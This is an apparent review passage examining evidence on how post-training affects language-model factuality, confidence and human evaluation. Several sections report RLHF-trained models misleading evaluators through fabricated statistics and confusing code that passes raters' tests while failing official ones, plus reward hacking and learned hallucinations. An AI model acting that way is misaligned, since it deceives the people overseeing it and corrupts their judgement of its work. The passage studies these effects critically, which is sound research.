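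Standard SFT raised the judge's preference by nearly 12 points but left the model slightly worse on held-out facts. The two results may not describe the same checkpoint, because the preference rates come from the fourth epoch and the factual scores from the end of training. It would also help to repeat the experiment on a larger model, since more of the facts in Alpaca are presumably new to a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

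A developer could instead remove the unfamiliar claims from the training data. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and two sets of long answers written by people. For each claim in an answer, they measured how much probability the model gave to alternative tokens that would contradict the claim. They cut the most uncertain quarter of the claims, had a language model turn the rest into fluent answers, and fine-tuned a second copy of each model on the result.

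The share of claims that a fact-checking program could support rose in all 32 comparisons. When the training data was all of one dataset, Llama's precision on biographies rose from 50% to 71%, and Qwen's from 50% to 54%. Wu and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar knowledge in the training data caused the hallucinations.

That conclusion fits Kaplan's results, but this experiment changed more than familiarity. The second copy learned from answers that made fewer claims, which may have raised its precision by teaching it to leave claims out, and another model had written many of those answers. GPT-4o, told to ignore truth, rated Llama's answers as less informative after this training in all 16 comparisons. It rated Qwen's as more informative in 11 of 16, so omission is a less convincing explanation for Qwen. A third copy, trained on answers that had lost a random quarter of their claims and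 gone through the same rewriting, would show whether familiarity explained the gain in precision.

### Errors above 95% confidence

Accuracy treats all wrong answers alike, but an error made with low confidence does less harm if the developer sends uncertain answers to a person for checking. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the errors that such a filter would miss. They compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 short questions from TriviaQA and from PopQA, a set that includes many obscure people and works. The models always chose the most probable token, and the researchers scored answers by string matching, accepting any listed name.

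They defined confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, that is

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

A confident error is a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.95. The arrows run from the base model to the post-trained one, and the last column follows from the other two:

| Model | Confident errors | Confident right answers | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
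|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 1,366 | 2,378 → 4,133 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 → 1,768 | 1,885 → 5,140 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 1,406 → 4,996 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 1,690 → 4,766 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 → 2,061 | 2,727 → 6,727 | 4% → 23% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. Confident right answers became 1.7 to 3.6 times as common, so a general rise in confidence explains only part of the increase in errors. Among answers above the confidence threshold, about one in thirty was wrong for the base models, compared with between one in ten and one in four for the post-trained models.

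Two annotators checked 500 of the post-trained models' confident errors and confirmed 493 as false, so faulty string matching doesn't explain the increase.

Other figures in the paper are less reliable. One table shows accuracy falling by 8 to 11 points after post-training in all five families, but another, which breaks the results down by dataset, shows it rising by 9 to 15 points for every model listed. The paper can't support a conclusion about accuracy until someone resolves this contradiction. The Llama 3.1 8B base model has 38, 23 or 63 confident errors depending on the table, and the post-trained Qwen3 8B has 1,768 or 924. In all the tables, though, the post-trained models have many times more confident errors than the base models, so that result seems reliable.

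### Which stage adds the confident errors?

Several training stages separate a finished assistant from its base model. To see the effect of each one, Huang and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open series built on Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published the checkpoint after every stage. The percentages in the third column are out of all the questions.

| Checkpoint | Confident errors | Confident right answers | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
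|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 6.5% | 4% |
| After SFT | 258 | 13.3% | 8% |
| After DPO | 621 | 21.3% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 852 | 24.6% | 13% |

Every stage added confident errors. SFT caused the largest relative increase, multiplying them by about four, while DPO caused the largest absolute increase, adding 363. RLVR increased them by 37%, although its reward doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Each stage's contribution might have been different if the stages had come in another order.

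This series is good evidence because its answers averaged about three tokens at every stage. In a second series, from Mistral 7B to Zephyr, a change in phrasing hid confident errors. The base model made 186, the SFT checkpoint 13 and the DPO checkpoint 655. The base model answered in about 3 tokens, but the SFT checkpoint used about 11 because it wrote whole sentences. A sentence contains words such as "the" and "official" that the model could easily have replaced with others, and their lower probabilities pull the average down even if the model is sure of the name. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, the SFT checkpoint had more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341.

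An answer of three tokens at 95% each has a total probability of 0.95³, or about 86%, so a 13% error rate among the final checkpoint's confident answers doesn't by itself prove overconfidence. The comparison between stages is stronger evidence, because with the same threshold and answer length, 4% of the confident answers were wrong before post-training and 13% after it. But four times as many answers also passed the threshold after post-training. Huang and colleagues could have lowered the base model's threshold until equally many passed, as in the matched-coverage test, and compared the error rates again. Without that comparison, it remains possible that post-training mostly shifted the scale of the confidence scores and did little to change how they rank the answers.

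Totals also can't show where the new confident errors came from. The base model may have answered some of those questions wrong with low confidence and others correctly. A paired table, which compares the checkpoints question by question, would separate old mistakes that the model now makes with more confidence from new ones.

Huang and colleagues blame the shape of the training objectives. The DPO loss has no minimum at any finite gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, so training always gains a little by widening the gap, even when the model knows nothing about the subject. They tested this by putting a ceiling on the gap. Once a pair reaches the ceiling, it no longer affects the weights, and the ceiling is lower for prompts on which the starting model is less certain. (F-DPO, the method that subtracts 100 inside the loss, pushes in the opposite direction.)

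This is the paper's most controlled experiment, because both versions start from the same Mistral 7B checkpoint and train on the same preference pairs. The starting checkpoint made 1,615 confident errors. After eight epochs, the number was 2,409 with standard DPO and 1,559 with the ceiling. By the tenth epoch, standard DPO had also lost almost 5 points of accuracy, while the version with the ceiling had lost none.

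But after one epoch, the counts were 1,630 and 1,591, hardly different from each other or from the start. The experiment shows that prolonged DPO on a small set of pairs can produce confident errors and that a ceiling prevents them. It is weaker evidence about the effects of ordinary DPO, because many developers stop after one or a few epochs.

### Is it the weights or the chat template?

In these tests, only the post-trained models received their questions in a chat template, which might itself make a model sound surer. To check, Huang and colleagues also gave three post-trained models the question with only "Q:" before it and "A:" after it. The last two columns below are a reanalysis of their counts, and show the share of the increase over the base model that remains without the template.

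| Model | Base, worked examples | Post-trained, chat template | Post-trained, bare question | Increase remaining, by count | Increase remaining, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% | 50% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% | 61% |

With the template, Mistral's confident errors rose by 1,567 over the base model, and 801 of these extra errors, or 51%, remained with the bare question. Errors rose by a factor of 13.7 without the template and by a further factor of 1.9 with it. On a logarithmic scale, which treats the causes as multiplying, the increase without the template accounts for 80% of the total.

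Huang and colleagues conclude that changes in the weights account for the "dominant portion" of the overconfidence. That is barely true of Mistral and untrue of the other two models when measured by count, but on the log scale the weight changes account for half or more in all three. The data give no reason to prefer either scale, so the claim is too strong.

The test also lacks a fourth condition, the base model with a chat template. Without it, we can't tell whether the template raises any model's confidence or only that of a model trained with it. If the base model hardly responds to the template, then the effect exists because post-training taught the model to respond to it, and it would be odd to subtract that effect from what training did. People always use the finished assistant with the template, so the full increase in confidence is the relevant one for them.

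The printed prompts also differ, although Huang and colleagues describe the bare prompt as identical to the base model's. The base model's prompt includes two worked examples and an instruction to give only the name, and the bare prompt has neither. A post-trained model may answer a bare question with a full sentence, which would lower its measured confidence for the same reason as with Zephyr's SFT checkpoint. The weights' share would then be larger than the table suggests. The missing instruction and examples could also affect confidence in other ways. Leaving them out seems unlikely to multiply confident errors by 4 to 14 on its own, so the weights probably matter in all three models, but how much is still unknown.

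Huang and colleagues also examined the 32 layers of Mistral 7B, using a method that converts each layer's state into a provisional prediction. For confident errors, the scores of the two leading tokens stayed almost equal until about layer 26, and then the gap grew past 4 points within three layers. The same happened for confident right answers and for the base model's few confident errors. This similarity isn't surprising, because all of these answers ended with a probability above 95%, which requires a large gap in the final layer. The analysis shows at which layers confidence appears, but not why post-training makes it appear more often.

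### False statements inside rewarded answers

RLVR can reward a response that contains false statements, as long as its final answer is right. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) tested whether models learn those statements. In the paper's example, a model correctly answers "Mount Everest" but claims in its reasoning that the mountain is in Arizona. If training makes the whole response more likely, it may also make the model more likely to place Everest in Arizona.

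The researchers trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on 3,609 questions at a time, either from TriviaQA or about stories and articles they had first taught the models in extra training. They saved eight checkpoints at equal intervals during an epoch of reinforcement learning. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to find false statements in responses with correct final answers by checking them against the source text or the web. In a human check of 200 sampled statements flagged in the TriviaQA responses, 98% were false. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement.

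GPT-4.1-mini then turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement as one option and three other plausible options. For a statement h that appeared just after checkpoint p, the memorisation score is

m(h) = (average of a over the checkpoints after p) − (a at checkpoint p)

where a is 1 if the checkpoint chooses the false statement and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 5 points means that models chose the statements 5 percentage points more often after producing them than just before.

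The average was 4.83 points, and it was positive for every model on both sets of questions. Training could also make a model favor its own false statements more in general, by sharpening its preferences. To control for this, Atmakuru and Goyal scored unrewarded false statements from the models' responses to 1,000 held-out questions. These averaged 0.17 points.

A second control, closer still, used false statements from responses that gave wrong final answers to the training questions. Those responses went through the same training, except that the algorithm made them less likely. The scores ranged from −3.0 to −0.1 on TriviaQA and from −1.3 to 1.2 on the stories. The models learned the statements in the responses that training reinforced, so it is hard to attribute the 4.83 points to mere exposure to a topic.

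Models trained for reasoning often make a statement and later withdraw it. On TriviaQA, Atmakuru and Goyal paired withdrawn false statements with uncorrected ones from the same response. The average scores of the two groups differed by less than 0.2 points for every model, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The labels were 87% to 91% accurate, so errors in them would slightly obscure a real difference but not hide a large one. A reader of the whole response would know that the statement had been withdrawn, but the training update raises the probability of every token in a rewarded response, including those of the withdrawn statement.

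The effect was larger for harder questions, and the training algorithm suggests why. The algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question, eight in this case, and weights each one by its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one response in eight is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, its advantage is 2.65. If seven are correct, each of those seven has an advantage of 0.38. A false statement in the only correct response to a hard question is therefore reinforced about seven times as strongly as one in a correct response to an easy question.

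Common safeguards had little effect. A penalty for drifting from the starting model lowered the scores on the stories by only half a point on average. After a second epoch, the models still mostly chose the false statements they had learned in the first.

The multiple-choice test limits what these numbers mean because, as Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge, choosing a false statement from a list is not the same as asserting it unprompted. When they checked 200 of the TriviaQA questions by hand, only 39 included the true answer, and in the rest a model could only choose among false statements. The results are more informative when the model could avoid choosing a false statement. On the 39 questions, choices of the true answer fell from 27 to 15 over the epoch, and choices of the false statement rose from 8 to 14. In another version, "None of the above" replaced one of the options, and the models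 chose it 7.2 points less often after a false statement had earned a reward. The study's closest test to ordinary use measured the probability of producing the false statement in response to the original question, which also rose sharply after the update.

The same training runs made the models more accurate. During the epoch in which Atmakuru and Goyal measured memorisation, accuracy on the held-out test questions rose by an average of 7.0 points for the stories and 1.7 for TriviaQA. After a second epoch the gains were 8.9 and 3.2. Since the models had never trained on these questions, they probably improved by making better use of what they had already learned. The 4.83 points can't be subtracted from these gains, because accuracy was measured on all the test questions, while the memorisation score covers a selected set of statements that the researchers knew to be false. Measuring the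 net effect would require collecting free-form answers to the same questions from the first and last checkpoints and counting the true and false claims in each.

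## Human raters tested against an answer key

Comparing checkpoints against an answer key can reveal new errors. To test whether people would notice those errors, researchers ask them to judge answers whose correctness is already known. Unlike large-scale preference votes, this method records both whether people approved of an answer and whether they were right to.

The most useful measure is the false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. Suppose a checkpoint answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and raters approve 40 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Its approval rate is 60% and its false approval rate is 40%. After more training it still gets 50 right, and raters still approve 40 of the right answers but now approve 30 of the wrong ones. Approval has risen to 70% and false approval to 60%, with no change in accuracy. The researcher should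 also report how often raters approve right answers, because raters who had become more trusting would approve more answers of both kinds.

### Answers with planted errors

It helps to know how well raters spot errors before testing what training does. In *Style Over Substance: Evaluation Biases for Large Language Models*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer each of 40 general questions in twelve ways. The answers were correct, contained factual errors of varying number and severity, or contained spelling or grammatical mistakes, and each kind came in versions of about 100 and about 50 words. The researchers checked every answer and edited those in which GPT-4 hadn't made the requested mistakes.

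Some 377 crowd workers made 5,280 comparisons, seeing every pair in both orders. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged a sample of 200. The ratings below are on the usual leaderboard scale:

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
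| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Grammatical mistakes, long | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

Crowd workers rated long answers with about three major errors 55 points above short, correct ones. With that gap, the wrong answer should win about 58% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating from these workers by 121 points, while adding the major errors lowered it by only 66.

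The errors were obvious. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute playing and yoga. Many workers may have barely read the answers, although a 20-second delay before they could submit was meant to prevent this. Random clicking would pull all the ratings towards 1,000, but it wouldn't make length matter more than truth. Skimming could, because people who skim can see how long an answer is without noticing its errors.

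The experts rated the short correct answers 137 points above the long ones with major errors. Each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, so the size of the gap is uncertain. GPT-4 also penalized major errors heavily, but it rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones. It rated grammatical mistakes as worse than major factual errors.

Wu and Aji then asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. For accuracy, GPT-4 rated the short correct answers (1158) well above the long ones with minor errors (993), so some of its earlier preference probably came from valuing detail, which it had been instructed to consider. The separate question didn't help the crowd workers much, as they gave short answers almost the same accuracy rating whether those were correct (963) or contained several major errors (955).

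### Assertive and cautious answers

Features other than length can also hide errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether people miss more errors when an answer sounds confident. They gave five language models hidden instructions to respond either authoritatively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Other instructions varied the complexity of the language, and a baseline had none of these instructions. The tasks were summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions.

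Across 1,500 outputs, one group of crowd workers rated overall quality, a second looked for errors and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. Hosking and colleagues also looked for each type of error in 300 examples themselves, as an estimate of the true rate. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of outputs marked as containing a factual error:

| Instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
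|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Assertive answers had the most errors by the researchers' count but the fewest by the crowd's, so anyone relying on the crowd would have concluded that an assertive tone made the models more accurate.

The instructions changed what the models said as well as how they said it. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, and refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers' own error count is meant to allow for such changes, but it covers only about 60 examples per instruction if they split the 300 examples evenly. The percentages would then come from roughly 14 errors in the assertive answers and 6 in the cautious ones, too few to be sure that assertive answers contained more errors. The evidence that crowd workers overlooked more errors in assertive answers is somewhat stronger.

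The error checkers were told to use Wikipedia or Google, but they had little incentive to. They earned £0.60 for checking two outputs for seven kinds of error, which is less than three minutes of work at the study's median pay of just over £13 an hour. Their general impression of an answer also seems to have affected how they judged its facts. In an earlier part of the study, workers saw some outputs beside a prompt that the outputs hadn't been written for. They marked these as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

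Overall quality ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), so training on such ratings could make a model more assertive. Hosking and colleagues offer some evidence that it does. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of quality. They rightly call this evidence preliminary, since the models differ in much more than RLHF.

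### Approval before and after RLHF

A direct test has to compare the same model's answers before and after post-training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports this comparison on two tasks with known answers.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Several people working without a time limit had determined the right answer to each question. The researchers kept that answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

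Both models first went through supervised fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming. The researchers then trained copies with PPO on three rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments in an earlier study.
- Also for reading, a general reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena preferences.
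- For programming, a program that gave a reward if the code passed the two easiest tests.

The programming reward imitates how people check programs. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with the two-test reward (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49). The correlation between two people's verdicts was only slightly higher, at 0.63.

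Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers to reading questions, with three minutes per question and the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Each task had 250 questions. Evaluators didn't know which version of the model had written an answer, and none saw the same question twice. They earned more money for correct verdicts. An answer counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

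Wen and colleagues measured false approval only on questions that both versions got wrong. Otherwise the later version might look more convincing just because it failed on different questions. The arrows run from before RLHF to after:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
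| False approval | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF.

These figures also show that almost all the extra approval went to wrong answers, so the evaluators hadn't become more trusting in general. If correctness had stayed exactly the same, the change in approval would be the change in wrong answers approved plus the change in right answers approved, and the change in wrong verdicts would be the difference between those two changes. Solving these equations gives a rise of about 11, 8 and 14 points in the three columns for the share of all answers that were wrong but approved. The share that were right and approved changed by about −5, +1 and 0 points.

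False approval seems to have been measured on about 100 questions per task, so each rise has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way, and all three rises are larger than that. Most individual evaluators (71%, 76% and 90%) also made more mistakes after RLHF, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. These particular trained models did mislead people more, but another training run might not have the same effect.

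The trained reading models' arguments for wrong choices were more consistent and used more plausible invented evidence. In one case, an evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of fabricated statistics. This is more than a change of style, because made-up quotations and statistics are false statements. The answer key doesn't count them because it covers only the final choice.

The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Its faulty programs often passed every test an evaluator thought of. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier version's program passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test. Confusing code may have discouraged evaluators from looking for the fault, but style can't explain why the program also behaved correctly on the inputs people were likely to try.

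### What the re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found problems in its code. The most serious problem affects the reading task, where neither reward model received the passage during RLHF. Their input was only the question, the two options and the model's response. The task-specific reward model had also been trained without the passages. Without the passage, a reward model can score an argument on how plausible it sounds, but not on whether the text supports it.

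The language model also had too little information. The code cut each passage to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages contained enough to answer the question, and it classified 86 to 88% of them as insufficient. GPT-4o answered 92 to 95% of the questions correctly from the full passages, so it could at least do the task. In most cases, the language model couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so the only dependable way to raise the reward was to write a more persuasive argument.

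The models' choices fit this account. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the RLHF stage with the original code, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time. Even before RLHF, the published checkpoint chose B for 88.5% of questions.

In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to check. This problem is milder, and they didn't test whether it affected the result.

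As a check on their training, Wen and colleagues also ran it with rewards for true correctness instead of imitated human judgement. Correctness went up, and false approval rose much less than with the original rewards, which they took as a sign that their implementation worked. But the rewards in that run came from the answer key, not the reward models, so the check couldn't detect that the reward models lacked the passages.

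Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B because Llama 2 can't take in such long texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. (An appendix gives 36% to 70%, but the rise is large either way.)

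To separate the causes, they kept the new model and prompts but once again withheld the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the language model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passage was clearly needed to learn the task. But they had defined reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rose, and that didn't happen. This conflicts with their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original. The newer model or the new prompts must have mattered too.

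A rising reward with flat accuracy is also close to what the original human study found. Evaluators might have approved more wrong answers from this model as well, but Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat any of the human evaluations. They also didn't rerun the task-specific reward or the programming task with corrections. Even their successful model got over a quarter of the questions wrong, and its arguments for those answers may have become more convincing. Their result overturns the claim that RLHF with this kind of reward leaves correctness unchanged, but they didn't measure how often people approve wrong answers.

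### The reply, and what remains in dispute

The original researchers defended the design by saying that popular training software commonly truncates inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. They still consider the effect unintended, though they call the trained model a "model organism", meaning a system that researchers build to study a problem, and they accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

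The point about hurried raters is partly fair, because people do often judge answers without reading the source. But the evaluators in this experiment had the passage and three minutes to consult it. The earlier debate studies that the reply cites as precedent also gave judges help that this reward model didn't have, such as a tool that verified quotations. The truncation is harder to defend as realistic, because a developer who noticed that the model couldn't see the relevant text in most examples would presumably fix it before training.

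Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper never mentions these choices. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, even though that model received part of it. Readers could hardly have inferred the problem from the table.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users. They dispute whether this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF, where paid annotators supply the feedback. Their objection seems right for the reading task, and the rise of 24 points shouldn't be used as an estimate for a well-run pipeline. The programming result is less affected because its reward came from running the code, but the experiment still needs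 to be repeated without the length limits.

### A decisive repeat

The most informative new experiment would train the same base model twice, once with the full passages and once with the shortened ones, changing nothing else, and show people the outputs of both models. Before RLHF, the researchers should confirm that the reward model can use the passage, for instance by testing whether it scores arguments for right answers above equally fluent arguments for wrong ones. They should also check that the language model's choices don't depend on which option comes first.

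Each version also needs several training runs. If false approval had a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, five runs of each version would be enough to confirm a 20-point rise but not a 4-point rise.

The human study can keep most of the original procedure, including the hidden model names, the answer key and the rule that nobody sees a question twice. It should report how often raters approve right answers as well as how often they approve wrong ones. For the reading task, the researchers should also check the quotations and factual claims in each argument.

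The original design also had no style-matched arm, in which evaluators see both checkpoints' answers rewritten in the same style with the claims unchanged. If evaluators' approval of wrong answers after RLHF drops back to its pre-RLHF level in this arm, presentation was misleading them. If it stays high, the more likely cause is the content of the arguments, such as fabricated evidence. Code suits this comparison particularly well because researchers can tidy a confusing program, then run both versions on the same inputs to check that they behave alike.

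## Evidence from token probabilities and internal representations

Scoring a model's written answers with answer keys or raters doesn't show whether post-training added knowledge or only led the model to use what it already had. Researchers have looked for evidence by comparing the probabilities that base and post-trained models give to each token. They have also compared the models' activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as a model processes text.

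### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, the stage that produces the base model, and that post-training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is true, a few examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant, so they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

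A thousand examples can't contain many facts, so this is good evidence that a model can please readers without learning much. The comparison measured preference, not factual accuracy, so it is weak evidence about truthfulness. It also doesn't rule out that training on far more data adds knowledge.

### Counting changed tokens

For more direct evidence, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a post-trained model answer prompts, always choosing its most probable token. For each token in an answer, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer before that token, and recorded where the token came in the base model's ranking. Over 1,000 prompts, the base version of Llama 2 7B ranked the chat version's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time.

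The tokens outside the base model's top three were often words such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". Facts mostly appeared where both models ranked the same token first. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first. Lin and colleagues concluded that the knowledge in the answers comes mainly from the base model.

The method makes the two models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model always receives the post-trained model's answer so far, including any good choices in it. For example, once an answer contains the first token of "Chihuahua", a model can predict the rest of the word with very little information about dogs.

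The share of changed tokens also doesn't measure the share of changed claims. If an answer falsely says that a poverty rate of 11.4 percent means one American in six is poor, replacing "six" with "nine" makes the claim true but changes only one token of perhaps fifty. Words that look stylistic can also change what an answer says, since "cannot" reverses a sentence and "sorry" may begin a refusal.

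A later experiment on mathematics shows that a few tokens can have a large effect. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained by RLVR. The team measured how much each version's token probabilities differed from the base model's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and log 2 when they don't overlap. On competition problems, the divergence was close to zero at over 83% of positions for one trained version and over 98% for the other.

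The team then replaced a small fraction of the tokens in the base model's solutions with the trained model's choices as the solutions were being generated, which progressively recovered the accuracy gained from training. Putting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's solutions brought accuracy back down to the base level. So a change to few tokens is not necessarily superficial. At the positions that differed most, training had mainly moved probability among tokens to which the base model already gave high probability, which suggests better use of existing abilities. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions than RLVR did.

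### Reasoning tasks and new facts

Researchers at the data company Scale AI challenged the hypothesis in 2024. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on growing amounts of data. They used up to 7,500 examples for school mathematics, 2,700 for questions that combine facts, 10,000 for coding, and 5,000 or 15,000 for following instructions. Accuracy kept rising, roughly as

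P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 4, sixteen times as much data would double the accuracy. The curve has to flatten eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. In another test, they trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the mathematics problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%, yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time.

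These results are evidence against the claim that post-training teaches only style, but they don't establish whether factual knowledge grew. In one of the mathematics problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. Every figure needed is in the problem, so a model can learn to solve it without learning any fact about the world.

Questions that combine facts are harder to interpret. For example, to name the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, the model needs to know that Shirley Temple played the part and that she became Chief of Protocol. If it could already state both facts but not combine them, training could make its answer correct without adding either fact. Testing the model on each fact separately, before and after training, would show whether it had gained a missing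 fact or only learned to combine facts it already had.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested a base model on direct questions about 100 news events from after its March 2023 cutoff date. Without any information about the events, it answered 8% correctly. A copy fine-tuned on older questions that require combining facts answered 32% correctly, four times as many, although its fine-tuning data contained nothing about the events. The copy may have guessed better or made better use of hints in the pre-training data.

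They then fine-tuned both models on the events. Accuracy on the direct questions rose to 65% and 81%, but those questions were in the training data, so the models may have memorised the answers. Follow-up questions are a better test because the model has to use what it learned. For example, a model that has learned who had Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023 has to name that artist's father. Accuracy on these questions rose from 12% to 37% for the base model and from 27% to 55% for the other model. Fine-tuning can therefore add facts that a model can use, which contradicts the strictest version of the hypothesis. This result doesn't show how many facts a developer's ordinary post-training adds.

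### How little it takes to recover a gain

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of post-training is superficial. They froze every layer of a Llama 2 base model except the last, which turns the final activations into token scores. Then they trained that output layer to copy the token probabilities of Llama-2-Chat. The TruthfulQA figures are the share of free answers that were both true and informative:

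| Model and test | Base | Base with new output layer | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, TruthfulQA | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| 13B, TruthfulQA | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| 7B, mathematics | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| 13B, mathematics | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |

The new output layer recovered 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA and 58% of the gain in mathematics. Chen and colleagues call the recovered part superficial and attribute the rest to deeper knowledge. The results don't firmly support either label. The output layer scores names and numbers as well as words like "However", so changing it can change which facts a model asserts. The part it couldn't recover isn't necessarily factual knowledge either. In one mathematics problem, the adjusted model set out its steps much as the chat model did but made an arithmetic error, adding $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

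Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to limit the test to one layer. They ask how short a program can be if it has access to the model's weights θ and must reach a score of δ on a task T:

C(T at δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program P for which score(P, θ) ≥ δ

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all compressed. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the published lengths are upper limits.

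A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, was enough for the base version of Olmo 3 32B to solve 72.2% of school mathematics problems. The smaller Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score as a base model. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference to its score, though its post-training data included training problems from the same test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. They reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that a little information can produce a high score even if reaching the highest possible score takes much more.

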